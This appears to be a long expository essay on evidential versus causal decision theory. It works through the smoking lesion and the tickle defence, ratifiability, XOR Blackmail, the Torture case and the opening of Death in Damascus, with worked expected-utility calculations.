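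The defence leaves EDT's formula unchanged. EDT has always used the agent's own credences, which should reflect everything she knows, including about herself. The figures of 74% and 26% describe a smoker and a non-smoker picked at random from the town. According to Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), Eells distinguished beliefs about a randomly selected person from beliefs about the particular person deciding, and held that only the latter matter to the decision. The objection to EDT looks strongest when people forget this distinction and treat the population's statistics as all the agent knows.

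Causal decision theorists suspect that the defence relies on causation without saying so. Vassend's *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (2022) argues that sophisticated versions of EDT imitate CDT by conditioning on confounders, the variables that create a misleading correlation between act and outcome. An evidential theorist may not call the craving a confounder, but she gets the right answer by treating it as one. Eells originally assumed that a common cause screens off its effects from each other, which makes the charge plausible. But Eells and Sober's *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (2022, first published 1986) defended EDT without that assumption and claimed that the theory's presuppositions concern rational deliberation, not causality. Their answer works for the town, where the resident takes her craving into account because she knows she has it, and would do so even if she had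 no views about what causes what.

Neal objects instead that the tickle defence is too clever. Almost everyone thinks the agent should smoke, but he doubts they think so because smoking would give her no evidence of the lesion beyond her craving. He suspects they simply see that smoking does her no harm. This seems right about most people, but it is an objection to EDT's explanation of why she should smoke. It doesn't undermine the tickle defence's argument that EDT permits her to smoke.

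### Jeffrey's ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey reached the same verdict without mentioning common causes. As Khan explains, Jeffrey thought that an agent should judge her options by the credences she expects to have once she has made up her mind, not by those she has while deliberating. He required a rational choice to be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best to her on the supposition that she has decided on it.

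A resident who doesn't know whether she has the craving tests refraining by supposing that she has decided to refrain, which lowers her credence in the lesion to 0.26. She then compares carrying out the decision with smoking after all. If slips between decision and act have nothing to do with the lesion, her credence stays at 0.26 in both cases. Refraining is then worth 735,200 and smoking 736,200, so refraining fails the test. If she supposes instead that she has decided to smoke, her credence in the lesion is 0.74. Smoking is then worth 265,800 and refraining 264,800, so smoking passes.

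Unlike Eells's argument, this one doesn't require her to know anything about her craving, but it does require her decision to provide all the evidence about the gene that her act would. Bas van Fraassen suggested a case in which it doesn't, because the gene also affects whether someone who intends to smoke does so. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* reports Ahmed's answer that the agent in this case chooses between trying to smoke and not trying. Trying isn't evidence of the gene, even though succeeding may be, so EDT recommends trying. The blog post accepts this answer, which seems to meet van Fraassen's objection.

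People who favour EDT because it recommends one-boxing lose that recommendation if they adopt Jeffrey's test. If an agent supposes that she has decided to take only box B, taking both still looks $1,000 better, so one-boxing isn't ratifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Eells's defence also leads to two-boxing. Both repairs therefore make EDT agree with CDT about Newcomb's problem as well as the lesion.

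Ahmed accepts the tickle defence only where people can notice the desire that the common cause produces, and he still defends one-boxing. In Newcomb's problem, everyone wants the money and knows the rules, so an agent may be unable to learn the predictor's forecast by introspection. Neal makes it a condition of the problem that nothing a participant knows, including how her own deliberation is going, should change her estimate of how likely the predictor is to be right, given her choice.

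If Ahmed is right, Gibbard and Harper were wrong to think that a consistent agent must either one-box and refrain or two-box and smoke. Their argument assumed that EDT's probabilities are the same in both problems. An EDT agent who can detect her craving but not the forecast has different probabilities in the two problems, so she can smoke and take one box. That combination earned the most of the policies compared earlier, and she wouldn't need FDT to reach it.

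### Agents who don't know what they want

The obvious weak point in the tickle defence is its assumption that agents know their own desires. People often misjudge what they want, and many psychological theories hold that people can act on desires they are unaware of. According to *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, there is no good reason to think that a rational agent must know all her desires.

Ahmed, following Horwich, suggested that an agent who didn't know her credences and utilities couldn't apply a decision theory. The blog post replies that this confuses following a rule with consulting it. An agent could reliably choose the act with the highest expected utility given her actual beliefs and desires, as EDT requires, without being able to say what those beliefs and desires are. This reply is harder for Ahmed to reject because he treats an agent's credences and utilities as a summary of her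 preferences, constructed using a mathematical theorem, and people can have orderly preferences without having worked out the summary.

The trouble can return even when an agent is almost sure of her desires. Suppose a resident of the town is 99% sure that she has the craving. People with the craving smoke more often, so smoking would raise her confidence to about 99.7%, and refraining would lower it to about 96.1%. Her probability of cancer would be about 0.890 if she smoked and 0.862 if she refrained. Smoking is worth about 111,000 and refraining about 138,000, so under EDT she should refrain. She should smoke only if she is more than 99.96% sure that she has the craving.

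A defender of EDT can fairly reply that this result depends heavily on the standard utilities, under which even a tiny amount of evidence about cancer is enough to decide the choice. If smoking were worth 100,000 to the resident instead of 1,000, being 99% sure of what she wants would be enough for her to smoke. Still, the standard utilities aren't unreasonable, and a theory of rational choice ought to give sensible advice to someone who is only fairly sure of what she wants. The tickle defence proves that EDT gives the right advice to an agent with perfect self-knowledge, but not that the advice is nearly right, or even right in most cases, when her self-knowledge is nearly perfect.

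Ahmed also suggested that an agent who starts out ignorant of her desire would discover it by deliberating. As she comes round to smoking, she becomes confident that she will smoke and infers that she probably has the desire. The blog post argues that this discovery comes too late or not at all. Once she is certain that she'll smoke, she has already decided, and the expected utility of refraining is undefined because she assigns refraining a probability of zero. Before then, smoking is still evidence that she has the lesion. If a resident who knows nothing about her craving goes from 50% to 90% confident that she will smoke, and learns nothing else, her credence in the lesion rises from 0.5 to 0.692. But EDT uses her credence in the lesion conditional on each act, which is still 0.74 if she smokes and 0.26 if she refrains.

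A better account of deliberation might avoid this problem. Khan reports that Simon Huttegger thought neither Eells nor Jeffrey had explained how an agent comes to know her beliefs and desires well enough to screen off the evidence. Huttegger built on a model by Skyrms in which the agent repeatedly recalculates her expected utilities and shifts her probability towards whichever act currently looks better. Skyrms doubted that deliberation would bring EDT into line with CDT. In Huttegger's version, the agent gains self-knowledge by deliberating rather than having it from the start, and the process leads an EDT agent to two-box in Newcomb's problem. Khan accepts that result but argues that the method doesn't generally reconcile the theories in Death in Damascus without questionable further assumptions. The debate continues in *Theory and Decision*, which published Eells's paper on metatickles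 more than forty years before *Tickles, iteration, and habits* by Easwaran, Levinstein and Shear (2026).

Ahmed had another argument, which requires much less self-knowledge. Suppose the agent knows that smoking is worse news than refraining, and that if she refrains, it will be for that reason. If she then decides to refrain, all she learns about herself is that she responds to bad news in the way EDT recommends, which isn't evidence that she lacks the gene. Smoking therefore can't be worse news than refraining, so the assumption that EDT recommends refraining leads to a contradiction.

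*Realistic Newcomb Problems* expresses some doubt that the reasoning works and questions whether the agent must know that smoking is bad news. The claim that a disposition to follow EDT reveals nothing about her genes leaves another gap, because if the lesion influenced which decision theory people follow, learning that she follows EDT would be evidence about the lesion.

### A lesion that affects the decision rule

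Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, builds a version of the case in which the lesion affects how people reason. He credits Nozick with discussing the same kind of influence in 1969. In Neal's version, everybody wants to smoke and has the same beliefs about smoking, but people with the lesion are more likely to use a decision rule that favours smoking, such as CDT. People without it tend to use a rule that favours abstaining. Since both groups have the same desires, an agent can't tell whether she has the lesion by examining hers.

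Eells had considered and rejected this route. In a passage Neal quotes, he argued that a rational agent's choice of decision rule depends on her rationality, so the common cause can affect only the beliefs and desires to which she applies the rule. Khan quotes a further passage in which Eells allows that a person's rationality has causes too, such as her training and genetic make-up. He thought the agent would regard their influence as "overwhelming" and the lesion's as negligible by comparison.

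Neal replies that this works only if everyone involved is perfectly rational. They must all have found the correct decision theory, which takes more than being disposed to reason well and trying hard to. Intelligent people have debated Newcomb's problem for decades and still disagree, so at least one side has been persistently mistaken. A lesion could be part of the reason some people make such mistakes. Neal adds that if assuming perfect rationality removes the difference between EDT and CDT, that version of the problem can't help us choose between them.

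Ahmed objected that if the lesion really causes smoking, it should make people smoke whether or not they have ever heard of lesions. But EDT and CDT give the same advice to people who don't know that smoking is a sign of anything, so a lesion that only switched them from one theory to the other wouldn't change whether they smoke. Ahmed concluded that the lesion must produce the correlation in some way that doesn't involve the decision rule.

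Neal agrees that this is correct for the story Ahmed had in mind, but tells a different one. In the past, everyone wrongly believed that smoking and cancer were correlated, though neither caused the other. Everyone wanted to smoke, but they wanted to avoid cancer much more. Because of the false belief, people with one kind of decision rule smoked and people with the other kind abstained. The lesion influenced which rule they used, so their choices created the correlation they had wrongly believed in. Researchers later confirmed the correlation. They also ran the randomised experiment that nobody can run on real smokers, and found no difference in cancer rates. Interviews showed that smokers and non-smokers had the same beliefs and desires. Neal admits that his story is rather implausible, but he thinks it isn't much more implausible than the original.

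Neal also finds Ahmed's position odd, because Ahmed himself has argued that in the prisoner's dilemma (the earlier problem of two people in separate rooms) a common cause can undermine the tickle defence by affecting how people deliberate. Ahmed might reply that the prisoners are both thinking about the same dilemma, while most smokers have never thought about the lesion. That is a good reply to the original story but not to Neal's, in which everybody has thought about the lesion.

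Neal says the agent in his case should smoke. Suppose you noticed that people who behave rationally, by your standards, get cancer more often than people who behave irrationally, perhaps because some gene affects both clear thinking and the risk of cancer. You would hardly try to protect yourself by acting in ways you considered foolish. Similarly, an agent who decides to smoke should accept that she probably has the lesion, and should smoke anyway because abstaining wouldn't remove it. If she later falls ill and someone asks why this happened to her if she is so clever, she can answer that she had the lesion through no fault of her own.

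Neal concedes that a familiar criticism of non-smokers is somewhat weaker in his story. In the original story, a smoker can tell a non-smoker that he could have done better, since he gave up a pleasure for nothing. In Neal's story, a non-smoker without the lesion lacks the disposition that would have led him to smoke, so he could have done better only by an unusual effort of reasoning. Neal acknowledges that these are intuitive judgements and that a defender of EDT might disagree. Nearly everyone agrees that the agent should smoke when the lesion makes people enjoy cigarettes, but nobody has shown that people agree as widely when the lesion makes them accept CDT.

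EDT may not even recommend refraining. Suppose 90% of people with the lesion use a rule that leads them to smoke, while 90% of people without it use one that leads them to abstain. An agent who doesn't know her own rule should value smoking at 109,000 and refraining at 892,000. An agent who knows she uses the abstainers' rule, however, has a credence of 0.1 that she has the lesion. If she would smoke only through some slip unrelated to the lesion, her credence stays at 0.1 whether or not she smokes. Smoking is then worth 893,000 and refraining 892,000, so EDT recommends smoking. This is the tickle defence again, with knowledge of her rule in place of knowledge of her craving.

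Neal stipulates that nothing before the decision reveals whether the agent has the lesion, and he declines to speculate about how EDT might avoid recommending abstention. His stipulation fits someone who is torn between the theories and will learn which one she follows only from what she does, but not a convinced evidential theorist, who already knows which rule she uses. If all the abstainers knew their rule and took it into account, they would all start smoking, and the correlation would disappear.

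### The vanishing correlation

Yudkowsky and Soares think that the original smoking lesion already has this defect. They agree with Eells (1984) that the case is contrived, and add that it is even more unfair to EDT than people generally suppose. An agent who follows EDT refrains from smoking because she believes that smokers usually have the lesion. But if everyone around her follows EDT too, none of them smoke, so there is no correlation between smoking and the lesion. For her belief to be true, she would have to live among people who decide in some other way, and not know that they do. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused", say they discuss it only for its historical significance, and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

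Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, reaches a similar result using the structural equations that statisticians use to model causes. He treats each person's decision theory and her beliefs about the world as variables that together determine what she does. In his model of the lesion, people who follow EDT or CDT act on those two variables alone, and the lesion affects neither, so it can influence smoking only if some people follow neither theory. He also proves that if everyone's beliefs about the population are correct, everyone who follows EDT performs the same act. The same is true of CDT.

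Sjölander notices a "touch of circularity" in this. Under EDT, an agent decides whether to smoke by considering how smokers fare, but how smokers fare depends on who decides to smoke. He answers that the agent's beliefs come first and cause her to act, and the facts may then turn out to match them. But if everyone in the population refrains, there are no smokers for her beliefs to match, and the probability of cancer given smoking is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero.

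To avoid this, suppose that a few people in a population of EDT agents smoke by accident. If accidents are equally common among people with and without the lesion, half of the accidental smokers have it, and so do half of the non-smokers. So if all the agents choose to refrain because they believe that smoking is evidence of the lesion, that belief becomes false. Smoking is then worth 501,000 and refraining is worth 500,000, so every EDT agent who knows this will smoke.

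The argument depends on the assumption that accidents are unrelated to the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe a case, the Cosmic Ray Problem, in which a similar assumption fails. An agent can take either $1 or $100. There is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. If she believes that she almost always takes $1, then taking $100 is a sign that a ray has hit her. Under EDT, she values taking $100 at $100 − $1,000 = −$900, so she takes the $1, and her belief remains true. A defender of EDT can ask why she would expect to take $1 in the first place. If she expects to take $100, then taking $1 is the sign of a ray, and she takes the $100. An agent can therefore follow EDT without having the bad belief, but if she has it, EDT gives her no reason to abandon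 it.

The smoking lesion can also be changed so that the correlation survives among people who all follow EDT. *Realistic Newcomb Problems* describes such a version, called "Smoking Lesion 2", in which the gene produces a desire so strong that people who have it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. If smoking is worth 2,000,000 to them, their expected value under EDT is 2,010,000 for smoking and at most 990,000 for refraining, so they smoke. People without the gene gain only 1,000 by smoking, and don't know whether they have it. They reason that everyone who smokes has the gene, so their expected value is 11,000 for smoking and 990,000 for refraining, and they refrain. Smoking and the gene remain perfectly correlated, and nobody has false beliefs about anyone else.

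This answers the argument from the vanishing correlation, but it makes the assumption about self-knowledge much harder to accept, because the agent must be unable to tell whether she has an almost irresistible desire to smoke. The blog post leans toward the view that the story is coherent, but expresses some doubt.

In Neal's version, the correlation persists in a population where some people follow EDT and others follow CDT. Sjölander's model can allow for this, because he notes that one can add an arrow from the lesion to the decision theory people follow. An EDT agent in such a population needn't have false beliefs about how other people decide, but she must either be unsure which group she belongs to or ignore what she knows about it.

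### How much of the objection survives

The tickle defence works against the version of the smoking lesion that most people have in mind. If the lesion gives someone a craving and she can feel it, EDT permits her to smoke, because the statistics that seemed to count against smoking describe people she knows less about than she knows about herself.

In the stranger cases that remain, an agent who isn't quite sure of her desires still refrains under EDT when the stakes are lopsided enough, and so does one who doesn't know how she makes decisions. Philosophers disagree about how much such cases matter. Ahmed says that someone who can sense the craving isn't in a real smoking lesion problem, and he doesn't think realistic cases of this kind count against EDT. *Realistic Newcomb Problems* argues that realism is irrelevant, because a theory has a serious problem if it gives clearly bad advice in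 any case we can coherently imagine. That is the better standard for a theory that claims to define rational choice, but it requires the advice to be clearly bad. Advice to refrain is clearly bad for a smoker who knows that she loves cigarettes, but EDT allows her to smoke. We have much less practice at judging someone who can't tell whether she has an overpowering desire, or whose genes determine her views on decision theory.

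The resident who is 99% sure of her craving avoids most of this difficulty. She isn't strange, she has no false beliefs about her neighbours, and she gives up a pleasure to protect herself from a lesion even though refraining can't change whether she has it. The case against EDT seems strongest here. Defenders of EDT would have to say that a rational person always knows her desires with near certainty, or show that further deliberation would lead the resident to smoke.

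The wider case against EDT doesn't depend on lesions. Vassend claims that EDT can't properly represent ordinary situations in which the best act won't influence the outcome the agent wants, and that conditioning on confounders doesn't help there. Yudkowsky and Soares are impatient with the smoking lesion but believe it points to a fundamental weakness in EDT. They think philosophers should demonstrate that weakness with cases in which neither ratifiability nor the tickle defence can save EDT, such as XOR Blackmail, in which an agent pays a blackmailer because paying would be good news.

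## XOR Blackmail: paying for good news

A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor, who never lies and never makes mistakes, finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how the homeowner would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these two conditions holds:

1. The house has no termites, and the homeowner will pay when she gets the letter.
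2. The house has termites, and she will not pay when she gets the letter.

The letter sets out this whole procedure, but not which condition holds. The homeowner receives it and has to decide whether to pay.

"XOR" is short for "exclusive or", the term in logic for "one or the other but not both". In the entry *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the word "blackmail" because the predictor didn't put the termites there and isn't threatening to do anything.

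*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) introduced the problem as "Evidential Blackmail". In that version, a program that trades shares assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who has read the program's code asks it for $100 million on the same terms as the termite letter.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* uses XOR Blackmail in place of the smoking lesion because the lesion story is open to the tickle defence and needs an agent who is unsure of her own desires. The homeowner in XOR Blackmail knows that she wants to keep her money and not have termites. Almost everyone wants that, so she learns nothing about her house from noticing these desires.

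### When the letter arrives

There are four possible combinations of termites and disposition.

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Disposed to pay | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000 |
| Disposed to refuse | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |

Her disposition determines what a letter would mean, but it does not affect whether she has termites. The letter is bad news for someone disposed to refuse, though *termite dilemma* points out that it is also a valuable free warning. It is good news for someone disposed to pay, and if she knows that the predictor is at work, not getting a letter is her warning. Both kinds of homeowner can therefore find out whether they have termites, but only the payer hands over $1,000.

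### Why EDT pays

Whether the homeowner would pay is evidence about termites only once the letter arrives. Suppose you toss two coins, and an honest friend who has seen both tells you that exactly one landed heads. If you see that the first landed tails, you know that the second landed heads, although neither coin affected the other. Similarly, once the homeowner has the letter, paying would show that she has no termites, and refusing would show that she has them.

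Under EDT, she compares a certain loss of $1,000 if she pays with a certain loss of $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she pays. She would pay however unlikely termites were to begin with, as long as she hadn't ruled them out.

EDT can recommend paying even if the predictor is imperfect. Suppose that 1% of houses have termites and that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whatever the homeowner does and whether or not she has termites. Given the letter, the probability that she has termites is about 0.01% if she pays and 50% if she refuses, so her expected loss is about $1,100 if she pays and $500,000 if she refuses. With these stakes, EDT recommends paying whenever the predictor's accuracy is above about 51.3%.

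Yudkowsky and Soares claim that neither self-knowledge nor Jeffrey's ratifiability test stops an EDT agent from paying, because she pays even if she knows she is going to pay. They are right if the predictor infallibly forecasts what she finally does. Even if she supposes she has decided to pay, a last-minute refusal would still mean she has termites, so paying passes Jeffrey's test.

The claim is less secure if the predictor forecasts her decision and can't foresee a failure to carry it out. If she supposes that she has decided to pay, the letter means that she has no termites, so refusing after all would save her $1,000. Paying therefore fails the test, as one-boxing does in Newcomb's problem. Evidential theorists can use this response only if they are willing to take both boxes there.

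Yudkowsky and Soares mention that making an EDT agent certain in advance that she won't pay also stops her from paying. Paying then has no defined value under EDT, so she can't prefer it. They cite Joyce's complaint that a theory can't be the correct account of rational choice if it works only when someone else has already identified the right act and convinced the agent she will choose it.

### Why CDT and FDT refuse

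An agent who follows CDT has some credence *p* that her house has termites. Paying can't change *p*, so her expected loss is $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 × *p* if she refuses. Refusing is $1,000 better whatever *p* is. If she knows that she follows CDT, she will conclude from the letter that she has termites, and she will still refuse to pay.

An FDT agent also refuses and concludes that she has termites. But when she imagines her decision procedure outputting "pay", she imagines a different forecast, which changes whether the letter arrives but not whether she has termites, because termites, like the lesion, don't depend on the procedure.

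Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an FDT agent and a CDT agent who have each refused to pay and found termites, and ask each what would have happened if she had paid. The FDT agent replies that the predictor would have foreseen her paying and would not have sent the letter, though she would still have had termites. The CDT agent replies that she would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have been $1,000 poorer. Her answer implies that a predictor who never makes mistakes would have made one. Her answer does her no harm here, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it hints at why CDT goes wrong in other problems.

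*Cheating Death in Damascus* makes a similar slip when it calculates the value of each act under FDT. Its formulas are:

- Pay: −1,001,000 × P(termites) − 1,000 × P(no termites)
- Refuse: −1,000,000 × P(termites)

With a 1% chance of termites, these come to −11,000 and −10,000. The first formula subtracts $1,000 even when the predictor doesn't ask for it. A homeowner disposed to pay gets no letter if she has termites, so in that case she loses $1,000,000, not $1,001,000. The correct value of being disposed to pay is −1,000,000 × 0.01 − 1,000 × 0.99 = −10,990. Refusing is better by 1,000 on the printed formula and by 990 on the corrected one.

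### Choosing before and after the evidence

On the corrected figures, EDT would recommend being disposed to refuse if the homeowner chose before any letter arrived. At that stage, her chance of having termites is 1% with either disposition, but her expected loss is $10,990 if she is disposed to pay and $10,000 if she is disposed to refuse. Under EDT, she would therefore pay up to $990 for a contract that bound her to refuse.

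Once she has the letter, EDT reverses this preference. Being bound to refuse would now mean that she has termites, so she would pay up to $999,000 to get out of the same contract. Her utilities haven't changed, and she foresaw that a letter might come.

In the original story, this reversal costs much more. A program disposed to pay loses $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal and $150 million in the rest, an average of $100.2 million, while one disposed to refuse loses an average of $600,000.

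Soares and Fallenstein describe two ways of choosing that recommend different acts here. An agent can update her credences on what she observes and then choose the best act. Or she can choose the best *policy*, a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make, and then do what it prescribes for the observation she actually makes. A theory of the second kind is called "updateless", because the agent chooses her policy before she updates. Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing policies can only help, since reacting to each observation in the usual way is one of the available policies.

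CDT's advice also changes over time, with bad results, in Counterfactual Blackmail, a different problem from their paper. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost both the researcher and a trading program at least $150 million unless the program pays $100 million within a day. The researcher will release the virus only if sure that the program will pay. Before the release, CDT favours being a program that refuses, because the researcher would leave such a program alone. After the release, CDT recommends paying, because refusing would lose more money. The researcher can foresee this and releases the virus.

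CDT recommends refusing to pay both before and after the termite letter arrives, so it handles the case without policies. XOR Blackmail therefore counts against updating and then following EDT, but it doesn't show that everyone has to choose policies in advance.

### How a defender of EDT might reply

A defender of paying can begin with the undisputed fact that, among people who receive the letter, everyone who refuses to pay has termites and no one who pays does. The payers lose $1,000 each, while the refusers lose $1,000,000 each. The payer also isn't deceiving herself, because she correctly believes that her house is sound.

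But this comparison leaves out everyone who didn't receive a letter. Suppose 10,000 homeowners would pay and 10,000 would refuse, and 100 in each group have termites. The predictor writes to the 9,900 payers without termites and to the 100 refusers with them. The payers look more fortunate only because the comparison omits the 100 payers with termites and the 9,900 refusers without them. Termites are equally common in both groups, and the payers have also given the predictor $9.9 million.

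The defender may answer that the homeowner isn't choosing on behalf of 10,000 people; she has a letter and should use all her evidence. This position is consistent, and it also leads EDT to take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. But it is awkward for anyone who defends one-boxing by pointing to how much one-boxers earn. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent learns nothing between the forecast and her choice that would make it matter whether we compare earnings from the start or only from the moment she chooses. With the termite letter, payers do worse over the whole course of events, so the defender has to explain why the comparison should begin only once the letter has arrived.

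Another reply is that an evidential reasoner who saw the problem coming would bind herself to refuse. That is true, and the predictor would then get nothing from her, but it helps only people who foresee the letter and can bind themselves. If a homeowner opens the letter without warning, EDT recommends paying and also recommends rejecting any late offer to be bound. She could have committed years earlier to follow whatever policy looked best in advance, which would cover letters she had never thought of. But then she would refuse because of the old commitment, which overrules what EDT now recommends.

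The defender might also ask how the predictor knows what the homeowner will do. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, considers predictors who simulate the homeowner. The simulation would be useless if she could tell she was in it, so a homeowner reading the letter can't be sure whether she is real or simulated. Treutlein argues that this makes an agent's reasoning "more updateless". The simulated homeowner reads the letter whether or not the house has termites, so reading it is weaker evidence than it first seemed.

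Whether this makes an EDT agent refuse depends on how she reasons about which copy she is. Suppose the predictor runs one simulation and both copies care only about the real house. She might reason that some copy of her was bound to read the letter, so reading it gives her no evidence about termites. Her credence in termites then stays at 1% whatever she does, and she refuses. Or she might give extra weight to possibilities in which more copies of her read it. Her credence in termites is then about 0.5% if she pays and 2% if she refuses, a large enough difference for EDT to recommend paying. The reply also doesn't apply when the predictor uses some method other than simulation.

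### A case without a predictor

Benjamin Levinstein, who co-wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus*, later looked with Yoaav Isaacs for a clearer case against EDT. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024), they agree with Lewis that EDT recommends "managing the news" but think Newcomb's problem was a poor example for him to choose. Philosophers still dispute the right answer to that problem, and some theories recommend one-boxing without valuing acts for the news they bring. Two such theories are FDT and Christopher Meacham's Cohesive Decision Theory, on which you should do roughly what you would have wanted, at the beginning of your life, to bind yourself to do.

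Isaacs and Levinstein also find fault with two more recent cases. In Frank Arntzenius's case, a predictor forecasts whether an agent will win her bets, and agents who follow EDT tend to lose money in the long run. They find such forecasts odd, along with the fact that the argument applies only to the long run. In Ian Wells's case, an EDT agent is guaranteed to end up poorer than a CDT agent, but the two have different credences about what they will do, so they don't face the same problem.

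XOR Blackmail does better by their standards, because CDT and FDT agree that paying is wrong, but they prefer their own case, Torture, which has no predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin in private. If it lands heads, they will free him unharmed, and if it lands tails, they will torture him. Before either happens, he goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round, a light flashes red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads, and otherwise flashes green. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that it shows red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory of the round. John has just seen a red light, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees one.

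Paying can't affect the coin, but EDT recommends it anyway. To see why, imagine 2,000 prisoners who would pay and 2,000 who would not, with half of each group facing torture.

| | Prisoners who would pay | Prisoners who would not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights seen by the 1,000 facing torture | 1,890 | 1,800 |
| Red lights seen by the 1,000 going free | 290 | 200 |
| Share of red lights that precede torture | 86.7% | 90% |

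John should be 86.7% confident that he faces torture if he pays, and 90% confident if he doesn't. A difference of three percentage points is easily worth a dollar, so under EDT he pays. Yet exactly 1,000 prisoners in each group face torture. The payers only see more red lights, so each light is weaker evidence of torture. Similarly, in XOR Blackmail, being disposed to pay brings letters to 9,900 sound houses.

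Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a company that forecasts your migraines to also send you some false warnings. A real warning would then be less worrying, but you would have just as many headaches. EDT doesn't recommend buying the false warnings in advance, but if you had just received a warning, you would be glad to learn that you had bought them. John pays now because paying is evidence that he paid in an earlier round.

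The calculation assumes that seeing red counts as evidence in the usual way even when John can't tell which round he is in. Some philosophers hold instead that he learns only that he sees red at least once. On that view, his credence in torture is about 84% whether or not he pays, and EDT recommends keeping the dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this dispute by adding a second coin, which makes one of the two lights bright and the other dim. John then never has the same experience twice, and they maintain that all the major views give the figures 86.7% and 90%. For readers who think an agent with memory loss is not fully rational, they suggest replacing the two rounds with a pair of twins who are sure to choose alike.

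They argue that the tickle defence fails here because the evidence comes from John's actual choice, and no feeling he notices beforehand can replace it. They concede that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change EDT's verdict. They reject such requirements partly because these sometimes forbid every available act, and in any case their target is the classic form of EDT.

Torture avoids the infallible letter-writer, but it needs erased memories or identical twins and a calculation that most readers will have to check. XOR Blackmail is easier to follow and has clearer stakes. Torture's one important advantage is that John directly tampers with the signal he is reading, which makes it harder to describe his payment as a sensible response to evidence. The case also turns a favourite argument for EDT against the theory, because the people who pay are poorer and no safer.

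Other authors have tried to show that agents who follow EDT lose money whatever happens. Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructs a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent will accept one by one although together they guarantee a loss. The bets are placed in a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and can't remember any earlier waking.

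Yudkowsky and Soares call EDT agents "systematically exploitable" because a predictor can take money from them at will. This gives little reason to prefer CDT, since Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe two scenarios in which CDT agents voluntarily lose money. In one, a single choice produces an expected loss.

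## Death in Damascus: a predictor who waits wherever you go

CDT tells the homeowner to refuse the termite blackmail, and few people would disagree. Critics of CDT therefore use a different kind of case, in which the predictor tries to be wherever the agent is. The standard example comes from a story much older than decision theory.

### The tale and the appointment book

In the version Gibbard and Harper published, a man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, recovers his "ghastly composure" and says, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The terrified man buys a camel that night and rides to Aleppo. The next day Death knocks on the door of the room where he is hiding. The man says he thought Death would be looking for him in Damascus. Death replies that he had been surprised to see him there because he already knew they would meet in Aleppo.

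W. Somerset Maugham had told the story in his play *Sheppey* (1933), and the title of John O'Hara's novel *Appointment in Samarra* (1934) alludes to it. Armendt notes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019) that other versions, set in other cities, go back to the ninth century and probably further.

The man in the tale runs because he doesn't know how Death works, and Gibbard and Harper turned the tale into a decision problem by giving him that knowledge. Death has an appointment book that lists a time and a place for each person, who dies if and only if the book correctly states which city he will be in at that time. The entries are written weeks in advance, based on highly reliable predictions. The man knows that the book has an entry for him tomorrow, but not whether it says Damascus or Aleppo. The web page *Death in Damascus*, which reproduces the passage, notes that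 it is missing from the free online draft of Gibbard and Harper's article, so they may have added the case late.

### Why the choice is evidence but not a cause

Whether the man goes to Aleppo or stays in Damascus, his choice is strong evidence that the book lists that city. But buying a camel tonight can't change an entry that is several weeks old.

The correlation comes from a common cause, something about how the man thinks that made him predictable weeks ago and will also lead him to one city or the other. Khan identifies this as the agent's "cognitive architecture". The causal graph is the same as in Newcomb's problem, with Death's location in place of the contents of box B, so a CDT agent who imagines changing his act doesn't change his credence about where Death will be.

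*Cheating Death in Damascus* uses a version of the problem in which the agent values his life at $1,000 and fleeing costs him $1, which matters to him even if he dies. Death is a perfect predictor who made his forecast yesterday and must stick to it.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 999 | −1 |

Neither act causally dominates the other. Fleeing is better by 999 if Death is in Damascus, and staying is better by 1,001 if he is in Aleppo. The man therefore can't ignore the forecast the way a CDT agent can in Newcomb's problem. He has to estimate where Death is, and his best evidence is what he expects himself to do.

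Gibbard and Harper's original case is symmetric, since fleeing costs nothing. Armendt cites Reed Richter (1984) for the asymmetric kind. Even a $1 fare means that the theories can recommend different choices.

### How confidence in one city favours the other

Let *d* be the man's credence that Death is in Damascus. Under CDT, he uses the same *d* to evaluate both acts.

- Stay: 1,000(1 − *d*)
- Flee: 999*d* − (1 − *d*) = 1,000*d* − 1

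Because Death never makes mistakes, *d* must equal the man's credence that he will stay. If he is 90% confident of staying, then staying is worth 100 and fleeing is worth 899, so CDT favours fleeing.

But suppose he sees this, starts packing and becomes 90% confident that he will flee. His credence that Death is in Damascus falls to 0.1, so staying is now worth 900 and fleeing is worth 99. If he then unpacks and becomes confident that he will stay, fleeing looks better again. This is *decision instability*, in which growing confident that you will do one act makes another look better. The difference is greatest when he is certain. If he is certain that he will stay, fleeing looks better by 999, and if he is certain that he will flee, staying looks better by 1,001.

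Newcomb's problem doesn't have this effect on a CDT agent, because taking both boxes looks $1,000 better however confident she is that she will do it.

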